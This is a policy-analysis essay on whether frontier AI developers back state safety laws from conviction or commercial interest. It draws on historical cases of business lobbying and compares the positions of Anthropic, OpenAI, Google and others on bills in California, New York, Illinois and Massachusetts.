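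If the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the start-up pays nothing, so its compliance costs give it a slight advantage over both of the others. The $10 billion company can gain an advantage only over other large developers, especially those just above the threshold, which pay about 2 per cent of their revenue, twenty times the share it pays. Two per cent is worth lobbying over, but it seems unlikely to decide whether a developer of that size survives. The exemption also creates a problem, because a company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $500 million suddenly owes $10 million.

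Stigler might not have been surprised by the exemption. He observed that small firms have more weight in politics than in the market, and that officials tend to favour them when handing out benefits. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, compared with 3.8% for the largest.

Critics can reply that today's exemption may not last. Ball argues that if a law defines the frontier by a model's characteristics, such as the computing power used to train it, AI's rapid improvement will bring more and more models over the threshold without any amendment. The law will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. A revenue threshold is safer in this respect, because cheaper training does not push a start-up's revenue over $500 million. But a legislature can still lower it, and regulators tend to extend successful programmes.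 Karapin and Vogel report that federal efficiency standards covered twelve household appliances in 1987 and now cover more than sixty products. That programme added products rather than smaller companies, so it is only a loose precedent.

The charge that large developers back regulation to build a moat against smaller rivals is thus a weak description of a law with a high revenue threshold. It is more plausible as a forecast of how the law might change. People can check that forecast, because large developers who wanted a moat would at some point have to lobby for a lower threshold or oppose raising it.

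Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 submissions to a consultation that the European Commission held in 2020, a year before it proposed the EU's AI Act. Every type of organisation supported some mandatory rules, but businesses worried less about AI and wanted laxer regulation than the others. The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. One might expect the opposite if strict rules mainly protected successful companies. But these are averages across many kinds of business, and a few leading developers could want something quite different.

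### Hedging against a worse rule

A company that would prefer no rule may still support one. Karapin and Vogel found this repeatedly in the history of US regulation of vehicle fuel economy and appliance efficiency. Manufacturers fought federal appliance standards through the 1970s. By the late 1980s, six states led by California had set their own standards, several more were about to, and an environmental group had successfully sued the Department of Energy for failing to issue national ones. The industry then supported a federal law, passed in 1987, that limited what states could do.

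Something similar happened with cars. California passed a law on vehicles' greenhouse gas emissions in 2002, and fourteen other states said they would follow, which would have put about 40% of new American vehicle sales under California's rules. In 2009 the major carmakers accepted a national version of those rules in exchange for an indefinite suspension of the state programme. The recession had also put pressure on them, bringing the domestic companies close to bankruptcy and in need of federal loans.

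In the same year, many businesses supported the bill to cap carbon emissions. According to research that Karapin and Vogel cite, industry would have preferred no change and backed the bill only once it seemed likely to pass. The version that passed the House would have blocked state cap-and-trade programmes for five years. It allowed so many offsets that it might not have required any actual cut in emissions for eighteen years.

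Karapin and Vogel studied 19 cases and acknowledge that government adopted a policy in all of them. They can show what these cases had in common, but not how often companies faced the same threats and kept opposing regulation.

A simple condition captures the logic. A firm backs a bill when

*B* < *p* × *A*

where *B* is the bill's net cost to the firm, *A* is the net cost of the likely alternative, and *p* is the probability of getting that alternative if the bill fails. Net cost means what the firm expects to lose minus anything it expects to gain. The condition assumes that passing the bill rules out the alternative, that nothing changes if both fail, and that the firm cares only about money.

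In a hypothetical example, a mild bill would cost a developer $20 million a year, and a patchwork of stricter state laws would cost it $100 million.

| Situation (all figures invented) | Net cost of bill (*B*) | Chance of alternative (*p*) | Expected cost without the bill (*p* × *A*) | Firm's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter state laws look likely | $20 million | 40% | $40 million | Backs |
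| The threat fades | $20 million | 10% | $10 million | Opposes |
| The threat fades, but the firm wins an exemption | $5 million | 10% | $10 million | Backs |
| No threat, but the bill brings $25 million in business from rivals | −$5 million | 0% | $0 | Backs |

The firm's position flips at a probability of 20%, where the two sides are equal. The bill and the firm's beliefs about AI are the same in the first two rows. A competitor that would incur a $50 million cost from the same bill would oppose it even in the first row, so two firms with identical forecasts can disagree about the bill. Federal preemption would push *p* towards zero for many state rules at once, so companies have a reason to care about it even when they have no strong view on any particular state bill.

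The condition is hard to test because outsiders can't see *p*, so anyone who already thinks a company is hedging can choose a probability that fits what it did. Changes in behaviour are harder to explain away. Appliance makers resisted tougher standards for products already covered by federal rules more than they resisted standards for new products. Karapin and Vogel attribute this partly to the fact that a federal standard for a new product displaced any state standards for it. Tightening an existing standard cost the companies money without bringing that benefit. When the Trump administration tried to end funding for Energy Star, a voluntary label that helps efficient products sell, more than a thousand companies and trade associations defended it. They had no worse rule to fear, but the programme was making them money.

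### Google and the state chatbot bills

The third row of the table shows why a company might support a bill and try to rewrite it at the same time. Each exemption lowers the company's compliance costs, and legislators are more likely to listen to a supporter than to an opponent.

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six resembled a law that Oregon had just passed. Such bills typically require a chatbot to remind users that it isn't human and to avoid encouraging suicide, and they add protections for children. But the six differed from Oregon's law in ways that helped companies. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed inside another service, which could exclude some popular Google and Meta products. The bills also restricted who could sue, and the strictest left enforcement entirely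 to the state attorney general. They also narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a child. Under Hawaii's bill, the company needed "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of the user's age.

Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. It did not answer Transformer's questions about its role or the exemptions. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls for a federal law to protect minors, including notices that chatbots are not sentient and a set procedure for conversations about self-harm. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had a different complaint about the Hawaii bill's clause on children's ages. It argued that even this wording could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data about users. The group's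 vice president said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with lawmakers.

Critics see the same facts as an attempt to pass a weak bill before a stricter one. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who was promoting a different bill in Hawaii, said legislators would feel that they had fixed the problem while children remained unprotected. This is hedging as the condition describes it, because a mild bill now makes a stricter one less likely later. A firm might also back such a bill because it sincerely believes that chatbots need some rules and that individual lawsuits are a bad way to enforce them.

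How much of Colorado's chatbot bill came from Google is in dispute. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* called it "a bill written by Google lobbyists" but cited no draft or correspondence to support this. Representative Sean Camacho, one of the sponsors, gave a milder account, telling reporters that the sponsors had worked with tech companies to find rules they could reasonably implement, as KSJD reported in *AI chatbots operating in Colorado would have to take steps to protect* (2026). He also thought the bill was narrow enough for companies to comply in Colorado without changing how they operated elsewhere. That would matter a good deal to a firm worried about a patchwork of state laws.

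Both accounts suggest that companies had a say in the bill, but not that they controlled it. The original version required companies to try to prevent sexually explicit output. On the Senate floor, Kyle Mullica, a Democrat, won an amendment that required chatbots to shut down any conversation heading toward such content, according to the Miami Herald. The Senate then passed the bill 24 to 11. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter died by suicide after a chatbot sent her sexual messages, still asked the governor to veto it, arguing that it protected platforms more than children.

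By September, five of the six states had laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The exception was Arizona, where Google had supported the bill.

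## Telling a belief from an interest

A developer that thinks AI is dangerous and a developer that expects a bill to hurt its competitors may send legislators the same letter of support. Nobody can tell from the letter alone which motive was behind it, and many companies probably have both. Someone committed to explaining companies' behavior by belief, or by self-interest, can also make that explanation fit almost any conduct.

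### How each account can explain everything

Nobody can disprove the belief account if researchers count every commercial interest as a belief. If two chipmakers lobby together against an export limit that would cost each of them billions, a researcher who codes "this rule would damage our industry" as a shared policy core belief will conclude that belief unites them. The researcher could say the same of any two firms that stood to lose from a rule. This mistake is easy to make because Weible and Nohrstedt define a coalition as people who share beliefs. Researchers can guard against it by recording what an organisation thinks about the problem separately from what it says about the rule, preferably using statements that predate the rule.

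The payoff account has the same weakness once its users count reputation, recruitment and staff morale as payoffs. If a developer backs a bill that costs it money, they can say the developer gained goodwill among officials, or attracted or kept researchers who worry about safety. If the developer had opposed the bill, they could have said it did so to save compliance costs.

These payoffs can be real, but they have to be large enough to explain the decision. If a bill cost a developer $20 million a year and replacing a researcher cost $500,000, supporting the bill would have to prevent 40 resignations a year for retention alone to explain the support. That is implausible for a company with 60 researchers but quite possible for one with several thousand. A critic who gives a figure like this at least makes a claim that others can check.

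Recruitment also makes the two accounts harder to tell apart. A company's support for regulation attracts researchers only if they think regulation is needed. The benefit to the company therefore depends on its employees' beliefs and would disappear if they changed their minds. As long as those employees were hard to replace, even entirely cynical executives could behave much as if they shared the belief.

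### Material beliefs and the munitions in German waters

Sabatier left room for self-interest in his framework, but researchers who apply it have mostly recorded beliefs about the good of society. In 2026, Pechmann and Hinkel tried to correct this in *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* by adding material beliefs to the framework's hierarchy of beliefs. Material beliefs are directed at short-term benefits for the actor or its own group, such as income or political influence, while purposive beliefs are directed at longer-term goals that benefit society, such as a clean environment.

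Pechmann and Hinkel tried this out on German policy for the roughly 1.6 million tonnes of Second World War munitions that lie in German waters, where they were dumped after the war. For a long time, German authorities removed munitions only when they posed an immediate danger. Pechmann and Hinkel interviewed people with a stake in the policy and analysed documents to trace how it developed between 2000 and 2021.

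At first a single coalition dominated the field and kept the policy as it was. Competing coalitions then formed, and in the last stage the two sides collaborated and the policy changed. Material beliefs, meaning the pursuit of money and influence, were present throughout, but their effect reversed. They initially helped keep the old policy in place. Later they aligned with environmental protection, and actors with either motive jointly advocated systematic clearance. This happened partly because the camps negotiated, but also because old coalitions dissolved and new actors entered the field.

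So the two kinds of actor cooperated when their different motives favoured the same policy, without having to adopt each other's motives. That is plausible, but it comes from one fairly easy case. Companies are paid to clear munitions, so they can profit directly from what environmentalists want. A frontier AI bill mostly imposes duties on developers, and any profit from it is less direct.

The definitions also combine two distinctions, who benefits and how soon, so some motives fit neither definition. A developer might support safety rules because a disaster caused by any company could destroy the whole market ten years from now. This motive is self-interested but not short-term. It also depends on the developer believing that such a disaster is possible, which is a policy core belief.

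Pechmann and Hinkel's finding about what people feel free to say is more useful for reading company statements. They found that both cause groups and groups with material interests may be constrained when they talk about their own kind of motive and more flexible when they talk about the other kind, contrary to the framework's hypothesis that leaders of cause groups have less freedom. If that holds for AI, what a company tells investors about a bill's cost deserves more weight than what it tells the public about the bill's benefits to humanity.

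### Needing an ally and agreeing with one

*Interdependency, beliefs, and coalition behavior* (Fenger and Klok, 2001) is a second attempt to join the accounts. It keeps the list of beliefs unchanged and adds the ties between organisations. Like Schlager, Fenger and Klok thought the framework failed to explain how people who share beliefs build and maintain a coalition. Earlier research had found that organisations' behaviour depends a good deal on how much they need one another, so Fenger and Klok proposed to explain coalitions by both beliefs and interdependence. They applied this to the American debate over offshore oil and gas leasing, one of Schlager's examples, and concluded that interdependence added significantly to what beliefs could explain.

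Suppose a safety group has the public credibility that a developer lacks, and the developer has engineers who can tell the group whether a testing requirement would work. If they also agree about the danger from AI, they have good reason to campaign together. If they disagree about it, they may still form an alliance of convenience on one bill. If they agree but neither needs the other, they will probably do little more than issue similar statements. If they neither agree nor need each other, they have no reason to cooperate. Rivalry can complicate this, because two safety groups that agree on everything may still compete for the same donors.

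A company that would gain nothing from a bill may still have a commercial reason to take a side on it, because it depends on a partner that has taken that side. For example, a small developer that rents all its computing capacity from one cloud provider may follow that provider's position. Someone who looked only at how the bill would affect the developer might wrongly infer that the two companies share a belief.

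### Wanting a law and settling for it

Business groups have often endorsed pensions, health insurance and similar programmes shortly before these became law. The political scientist Peter Swenson and others have taken this as evidence that business wanted the programmes. In Swenson's account, large firms that already paid for their workers' benefits gained by shifting the cost to the state, because their smaller competitors had never paid for such benefits.

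Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, objected that a stated position may be a genuine preference or a reluctant concession by someone who expects to lose. They called this "the problem of preferences". If a legislature is choosing between two versions of a programme that employers dislike, employers will support the milder one. If that version passes, a historian who looks only at the final vote will credit them with influence they had already lost.

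Support is sincere, in this sense, if the firm prefers the law to no law. It is strategic if the firm would rather have no law but prefers this one to whatever else is likely to pass. Under the support condition described earlier, a sincere supporter that cares only about money has a net cost from the bill (*B*) below zero, while a strategic one has a net cost above zero but below the expected cost of the alternative (*p* × *A*).

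Support for a policy can be both sincere and self-interested. In 1910 the National Association of Manufacturers sent questionnaires to 25,000 employers about automatic compensation for industrial accidents, and 95% were in favour. Most firms were tired of expensive and unpredictable lawsuits over injuries. By contrast, Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak, who sat on an official advisory council on the Social Security Act of 1935, estimated that "only about five per cent of employers" wanted anything like the Act. Hacker and Pierson argue that even among those employers, many backed it because they feared something worse.

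*The "Problem of Preferences"* (Broockman 2012) uses business archives to examine a harder case, the creation in 1965 of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for the elderly. Until late 1964 the manufacturers' association and the US Chamber of Commerce opposed any such programme. In January 1964 the Chamber's witness, Karl Schlotterbeck, told Congress that "we do not need social security medicine." In November the Democrats won a landslide that made some version of the programme almost certain to pass. By May 1965 Schlotterbeck was telling Congress that some retired people did have trouble paying for hospital care and that larger cash benefits would be the best remedy.

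Within weeks of the election, the manufacturers' association changed course and urged its politically influential members to back a voluntary insurance plan from John Byrnes, a Republican congressman. In February 1965 its supervisor of employee benefits wrote to Byrnes listing five features of the plan that he thought industry could strongly support. Swenson read this letter as a sign that business interests had shifted. Broockman replied that all five points compared Byrnes's plan with the administration's bill rather than with having no programme, so they didn't show that the association wanted a programme at all. In January the association had polled its members and found them almost unanimously against Medicare in any form.

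The tactic backfired. Wilbur Mills, who chaired the committee in charge of the bill, combined the administration's hospital insurance with Byrnes's plan and a scheme for the poor that the American Medical Association had spent more than $900,000 advertising. Byrnes struggled to argue against ideas he had been promoting, and the law went further than almost anyone had expected. A company that praises a mild bill to stop a stricter one runs a similar risk, because legislators can pass both.

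Broockman describes three other reasons to misstate a preference. An organisation may offer support to get into the negotiations. It may accept a law it dislikes because of how that law will shape later politics, as Mills seems to have done when he enlarged Medicare partly to head off demand for universal insurance. Or it may oppose a bill it would be glad to see pass, hoping for better terms. Because of this last tactic, a company's opposition is no more reliable as evidence of what it wants than its endorsement is.

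Swenson has not conceded the wider argument. *Misrepresented Interests* (Swenson 2018) disputes the view that business is always the welfare state's adversary. He has long pointed out that employers also expressed support in private, where they had less reason to pretend. The Byrnes letter weakens that defence because it was private too, and people writing to an ally don't usually explain circumstances they both know. Broockman accepts that the two associations may not have represented all businesses.

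Even if Broockman is right about Medicare, he has shown what these groups wanted but not why. The manufacturers' association kept its members' comments on Medicare in a file labelled "Taxation", which suggests that it was concerned about cost. It also declared in 1964 that protection against medical costs should come from "individual initiative", which fairly expresses a deep core belief about government. Either motive would have led the association to oppose Medicare before the election and try to limit the damage afterwards.

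### Five tests

An observation helps to decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, puts this as

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the conduct if belief prevails ÷ probability of the conduct if interest prevails)

Since most companies have both motives, the odds are best understood as a bet on which would prevail if they conflicted.

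To tell belief from commercial interest, an observer can look for situations in which the two would lead a company to act differently. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a company is equally likely to believe in a mild bill or to see it only as a hedge against stricter laws. While stricter laws look likely, either kind of company would endorse the bill 80% of the time, so an endorsement leaves the odds even. If the threat of stricter laws then disappears, a believer would keep supporting the bill 70% of the time and a hedger 10%, so continued support moves the odds to seven to one in favour of belief.

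| Test | If belief prevails | If commercial interest prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Cost compared with rivals | The firm sometimes backs a rule that costs it more than its rivals | It backs such a rule only if it gets something in return or avoids something worse |
| Bills with similar aims but different payoffs | It takes much the same position on all of them | Its position changes with the payoff |
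| Timing | It supports the bill while the bill could still fail | A hedger waits until passage looks likely; a firm that gains outright may come early |
| Clauses it bargains over | It defends the main duty, even at some cost to itself | It seeks exemptions, limits on liability and favourable thresholds |
| Conduct after the payoff changes | It keeps its position | It changes its position |

The cost test is persuasive when a firm passes it, because a firm that backs a rule despite paying more than its rivals has given something up. However, the cost is hard to measure. The relevant figure is the extra spending the rule would cause, rather than the firm's total spending. A developer that already tests its models thoroughly would spend little more under a law that requires testing, so supporting the law costs it little. But it may have begun testing out of conviction, years before anyone proposed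 the law, so failing the test is weak evidence against belief. Passing it can also mislead, if the firm was hedging or if another of its businesses stood to gain.

Comparing a firm's positions on several bills avoids the need for an exact cost estimate, since it's enough to know that one bill would be much better for the firm than another. If both bills would benefit the firm, consistency between its positions proves little. Bills also never differ only in their payoff. A company that supports one audit requirement and opposes the next may be acting on its commercial interests, or the second may be badly drafted. Whoever selects the bills can easily pick ones that give the desired answer. A fairer procedure is to write down the principles the company stated when it took its first position, and then use only those to judge what position it should take on the second bill.

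It also helps to compare what the same person tells different audiences. Broockman found that Mills readily discussed Medicare with groups of elderly voters in Arkansas but hardly ever mentioned it to local chambers of commerce. Even in November 1965, when he toured the state taking credit for that year's laws, he didn't mention Medicare, the biggest of them, to businesspeople. His silence is good evidence of what he thought business wanted, though weak evidence of his own convictions.

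Timing exposed the strategy in the Medicare case, and dated letters and testimony often make it easy to establish. Timing separates hedgers from firms that want the law, but those firms may still be acting from interest rather than belief. The employers who favoured accident compensation in 1910 wanted it for their own benefit and had no need to wait. Late support can also be sincere. Mills refused throughout his career to send a bill to the House floor unless he was sure it would pass, and a company with limited time and political credit may be just as reluctant to use them on a bill it expects to fail. Sometimes a late endorsement follows an amendment that removed a real objection, so a dated list of changes to the text is as important as the date of the endorsement.

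The clauses a firm fought over may be the most revealing evidence, but they are also the hardest to obtain because much of the bargaining is private. Firms are also likely to comment on how a rule would affect their own operations, since that is what they know best, and a sincere supporter will want a law that works. It helps to ask whether a requested change serves the bill's stated purpose or only the firm. Extending a reporting deadline from one day to three could serve both, if engineers need the time to find out what happened. An exemption for the firm's best-selling product is harder to justify by the bill's purpose. Even then, a firm may ask for more than it needs because it expects to give some of it up.

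A change in payoff is the closest thing to an experiment, because the incentive changes while the firm, and often the rule, stays the same. Most business representatives opposed the unemployment insurance law that Wisconsin put into effect in 1934. A historian quoted by Hacker and Pierson says employers there soon became "enthusiastic backers" because neighbouring states were considering more expensive plans. The Wisconsin law now looked cheap by comparison, which could explain the switch without any change in how employers saw unemployment.

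Other changes of position are harder to interpret. Hacker and Pierson point out that businesses may come to accept a law because they see no chance of repealing it, because they have managed to soften it, or because they have genuinely changed their minds. An industry's average opinion can also shift without any firm changing its mind, since the firms that a law hurts may close while those it favours grow. Following individual firms avoids this last problem. But a company that joined a campaign for money might later come to share its allies' beliefs and stay after the payoff changed, so its staying would be poor evidence of why it joined.

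Several tests that agree are stronger evidence than one only if they rely on separate facts. Suppose a developer endorses a bill the day after winning an exemption. It appears to fail two tests, because it endorsed late and bargained over a clause that favoured it. Both results reflect the same deal, so an observer who adjusted the odds for each would count that deal twice.

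## Which companies backed which state frontier bills

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in four American states took up five major measures on frontier AI. California had SB 1047 and then SB 53, New York had the RAISE Act, Illinois had SB 315, and the Massachusetts Senate added AI rules to an economic development bill. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, the Massachusetts rules are still under negotiation, and the other three are law. All five covered mostly the same companies, so comparing them shows how a company reacted as the terms changed and how its rivals reacted to the same terms.

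### What the measures require

SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have given California considerable control over how companies build and release AI. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). Developers would have needed detailed safety protocols and a way to shut the whole system down before training such a model, and they could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor and follow guidance from a new state board. Operators of large computing clusters would have had separate duties.

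SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, relies on disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model above the same computing threshold and have annual revenue over $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

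New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The legislature had also passed an audit requirement. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that negotiators quietly removed it after months of talks heavily influenced by industry. *Solving The RAISE Act Like a (fictional) New York Detective* criticizes the final Act for making developers describe how they use outside assessors without requiring them to use any.

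Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Starting in 2028, an outside auditor must check every year whether a developer is complying with its own published framework. The three enacted laws compared in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

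The Massachusetts Senate's *Amendment S.3228* (2026) includes an annual audit like the one in Illinois. It would also add a requirement no state has imposed before, that large developers hire outside evaluators at least once every 120 days to judge how dangerous their models are, regardless of the developers' own frameworks. The evaluators would have access to unredacted documents and the developer's most capable models. They would assess each type of catastrophic risk and how far the models could automate AI research, and they would have to say whether they disagreed with the developer's own risk report. They would publish their findings, with limited redactions, within 30 days of delivering them.

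A developer would also have to engage an evaluator within 30 days of each update to its risk report, which it must update at least every 180 days. On a plain reading, a developer that updated its report every 120 days could have three evaluations a year, while one that updated every 180 days would need about four.

Despite that scrutiny, the provision has much less legal force than SB 1047 had. Ryan (2026) points out in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the state could not use an evaluation to halt development. Only the attorney general could seek penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

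### Who took which side

| Company | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Massachusetts provision (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July: support only if amended. August 21: benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Endorsed, September 8 | Expressed support at signing, December | Endorsed | Supports |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Apparent input into amendments | Expressed support at signing, December | Endorsed | Opposes, prefers the Illinois audit |
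| Google | Raised concerns | | | | Opposes |
| Meta | Raised concerns | | | | |
| Microsoft | | | | | |
| xAI | Elon Musk, its founder, backed it in August | | | | |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | | | | |

An empty cell doesn't show that a company was neutral, because firms often leave lobbying to their trade groups. Chamber of Progress, for example, asked Illinois legislators to oppose SB 315 on the day the state House voted on it. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* notes that the group lists Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz as partners. That isn't enough to fill in their cells, because a trade group's letter is poor evidence of what any one member wants. Transformer had named OpenAI as a member of Chamber of Progress two months earlier, but OpenAI endorsed the bill.

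The objections to SB 1047 were fairly similar. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill created legal uncertainty, while Meta warned that the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

Musk was the exception, writing that California should probably pass the bill even though it would have applied to xAI as well as its competitors. His support for a bill that could impose costs on his own company is some evidence of belief, as are his years of calls for AI regulation. But he was also suing OpenAI at the time, so a critic could argue that he was content to see a rival regulated.

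### Anthropic and the two California bills

Anthropic's view of SB 1047 improved as legislators weakened the bill. In July 2024, Anthropic told them that it thought the core aims worthy but did not support the bill "in its current form", and it proposed substantial changes. The Assembly Appropriations Committee adopted some of these. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new text was about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. It said the benefits now probably outweighed the costs, but that it was not certain and some parts still seemed concerning or ambiguous. This was less than an endorsement. Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

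SB 53 started out milder than SB 1047, and legislators narrowed it further during the summer of 2025.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 before it was narrowed | SB 53 as of September 5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Required | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Money threshold | Over $100 million to train the model | $100 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue |
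| Maximum penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who could change which developers it covers | A state board | The attorney general | Only the legislature, with advice from a state agency |

If the computing power for a model had cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million, a hundred times the $1 million maximum in SB 53.

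On September 8, three days after the last of these changes, Anthropic endorsed the bill. Anthropic (2025) explained that SB 53 relied on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the same reason in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, saying the company had had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because AI was moving so fast that precise testing rules would soon be out of date.

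The timing of Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits a hedger reasonably well, because it came late but could still affect the outcome. The state Senate had already passed the bill 37 to 0, and the Assembly committee had cleared an earlier version 10 to 0, so the legislature was likely to approve it. Newsom's signature was less certain. He had criticised SB 1047 for focusing only on the largest models, and SB 53 kept that focus, though it also followed the advice of a working group he had set up. KQED thought Anthropic's support might help persuade him.

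By its own account, Anthropic faced little extra cost from the bill. It wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" it already followed, and Amodei made the same point about safety testing. The endorsement is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic backed the bill out of conviction, although it may have adopted those practices out of conviction.

The company also gave a reason that fits both accounts. It argued that without a law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, whereas SB 53 would create a "level playing field". A company would want its competitors to take the same precautions if it feared a catastrophe, but also if it had already paid for its own precautions and wanted its competitors to pay too.

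Anthropic's endorsement also listed ways to strengthen the law, which are harder to explain by self-interest. The company wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to have the power to update the rules, and it warned that a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful models. The request to let regulators update the rules ran against the latest amendment, which had just removed the attorney general's power to adjust the bill's coverage. Anthropic risked little by asking for more when the text was nearly final, but it had no need to ask if it only wanted the mildest available law.

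Taken alone, Anthropic's move from lukewarm approval to endorsement slightly favours the commercial account, because its support grew as the duties and penalties shrank. But its stated objection to rigid rules would have produced the same change. Anthropic pointed out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar safety practices, so SB 53 should have been easy for them to comply with too. Yet Anthropic was the only frontier developer among the supporters the Assembly committee listed for its September 11 hearing, though the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Ease of compliance may have been necessary for Anthropic's support, but it was evidently not enough to bring in the others.

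### OpenAI and the search for a common template

OpenAI took longer to support a state frontier bill, and it made a different argument. In August 2025 it wrote to Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed up to European or federal ones. It did not endorse SB 53, but Politico reported that Wiener had made the September amendments with apparent input from OpenAI and others. By May 2026 it was backing SB 315 in Illinois, which contained the kind of audit that California and New York had dropped.

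Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, told WIRED that the company's policy work now centred on passing a series of similar state laws. This makes commercial sense under the support condition described earlier. California and New York already required most of what Illinois was proposing, so the bill's main extra requirement was an annual audit. *Show Your Work* calls that audit relatively modest because it checks whether a developer keeps its own promises, not whether the promises are any good. Supporting similar laws in several states is also a hedge, because OpenAI would face less risk of harsher or more inconsistent rules if other states copied Illinois.

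OpenAI's stated reason was that more capable systems need clear expectations about safety, transparency and accountability. This is consistent with hedging, but also with a sincere belief that developers need oversight and that one set of rules works better than many. OpenAI had complained of legal uncertainty in 2024, well before it had any state law it liked, so its concern for uniformity predates the Illinois bill.

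Critics can point out that OpenAI had earlier supported another Illinois bill, which would have let AI companies escape liability if their models caused catastrophic harm. Lehane later told WIRED that the blanket support had been an oversight and that the company never backed the liability shield. If he is right, the episode is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives. If he isn't, OpenAI accepted an audit only after failing to get protection from lawsuits, which is what one would expect, under the clauses test, of a firm guided by commercial interest. His explanation deserves some caution because it came after the criticism, but large companies do sometimes endorse bills without considering every clause.

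The pattern across states is consistent with companies mostly supporting laws that require little more than they already do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Its analysis runs only to June 2026, a month before the Massachusetts Senate voted.

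### How Massachusetts went further

The Massachusetts rules were at first similar to California's. On July 8, 2026, the state House passed an economic development bill by 148 votes to 2, with no frontier AI provisions. The Senate's version had some, and on July 23 Senator Rush offered a floor amendment, Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), that added the risk reports, the annual audit and the 120-day evaluations. Senators approved the $575.4 million package just after midnight, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

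Anthropic had been working on the issue for weeks. It paid for MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026), a survey of 1,264 registered voters conducted between June 23 and July 1 and released on July 20. Three-quarters of respondents supported the proposed rules and 13% opposed them. The published summary gives results for nine requirements, such as reporting urgent safety problems within 24 hours, but outside evaluation is not among them. The poll is therefore good evidence that Anthropic wanted a Massachusetts law, but it doesn't indicate that the company was already pressing for outside evaluation, the strictest part.

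However, Anthropic welcomed the stricter text as soon as the Senate passed it. Cesar Fernandez, who runs the company's state government relations, wrote that it "raises the bar on AI safety" without stopping innovation, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic called the proposal the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. Two safety groups, Encode and Secure AI Project, also support it.

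OpenAI objected to the provision in letters to the negotiators and its sponsor, Senator Barry Finegold, on August 18 and 19. It asked them to copy Illinois instead and warned against "fragmented oversight" across the country. Donnie Fowler, who heads OpenAI's state policy work, told Ryan that the Illinois audit resembled an annual car inspection, while the Massachusetts evaluations were more like taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI also argued that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks that worried legislators.

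The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported in September that Google also opposed the proposal. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), Google objected that no testing standards exist yet, so developers could not be sure what results an evaluation would produce or whether they had complied.

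The text supports some of these objections better than others, and Google's has a solid basis. The evaluations would start on January 1, 2027, or 180 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The attorney general would have a year from the law's effective date to produce a plan that includes standards for qualifying evaluators. So developers could have to hire several rounds of evaluators before the state had decided who was qualified.

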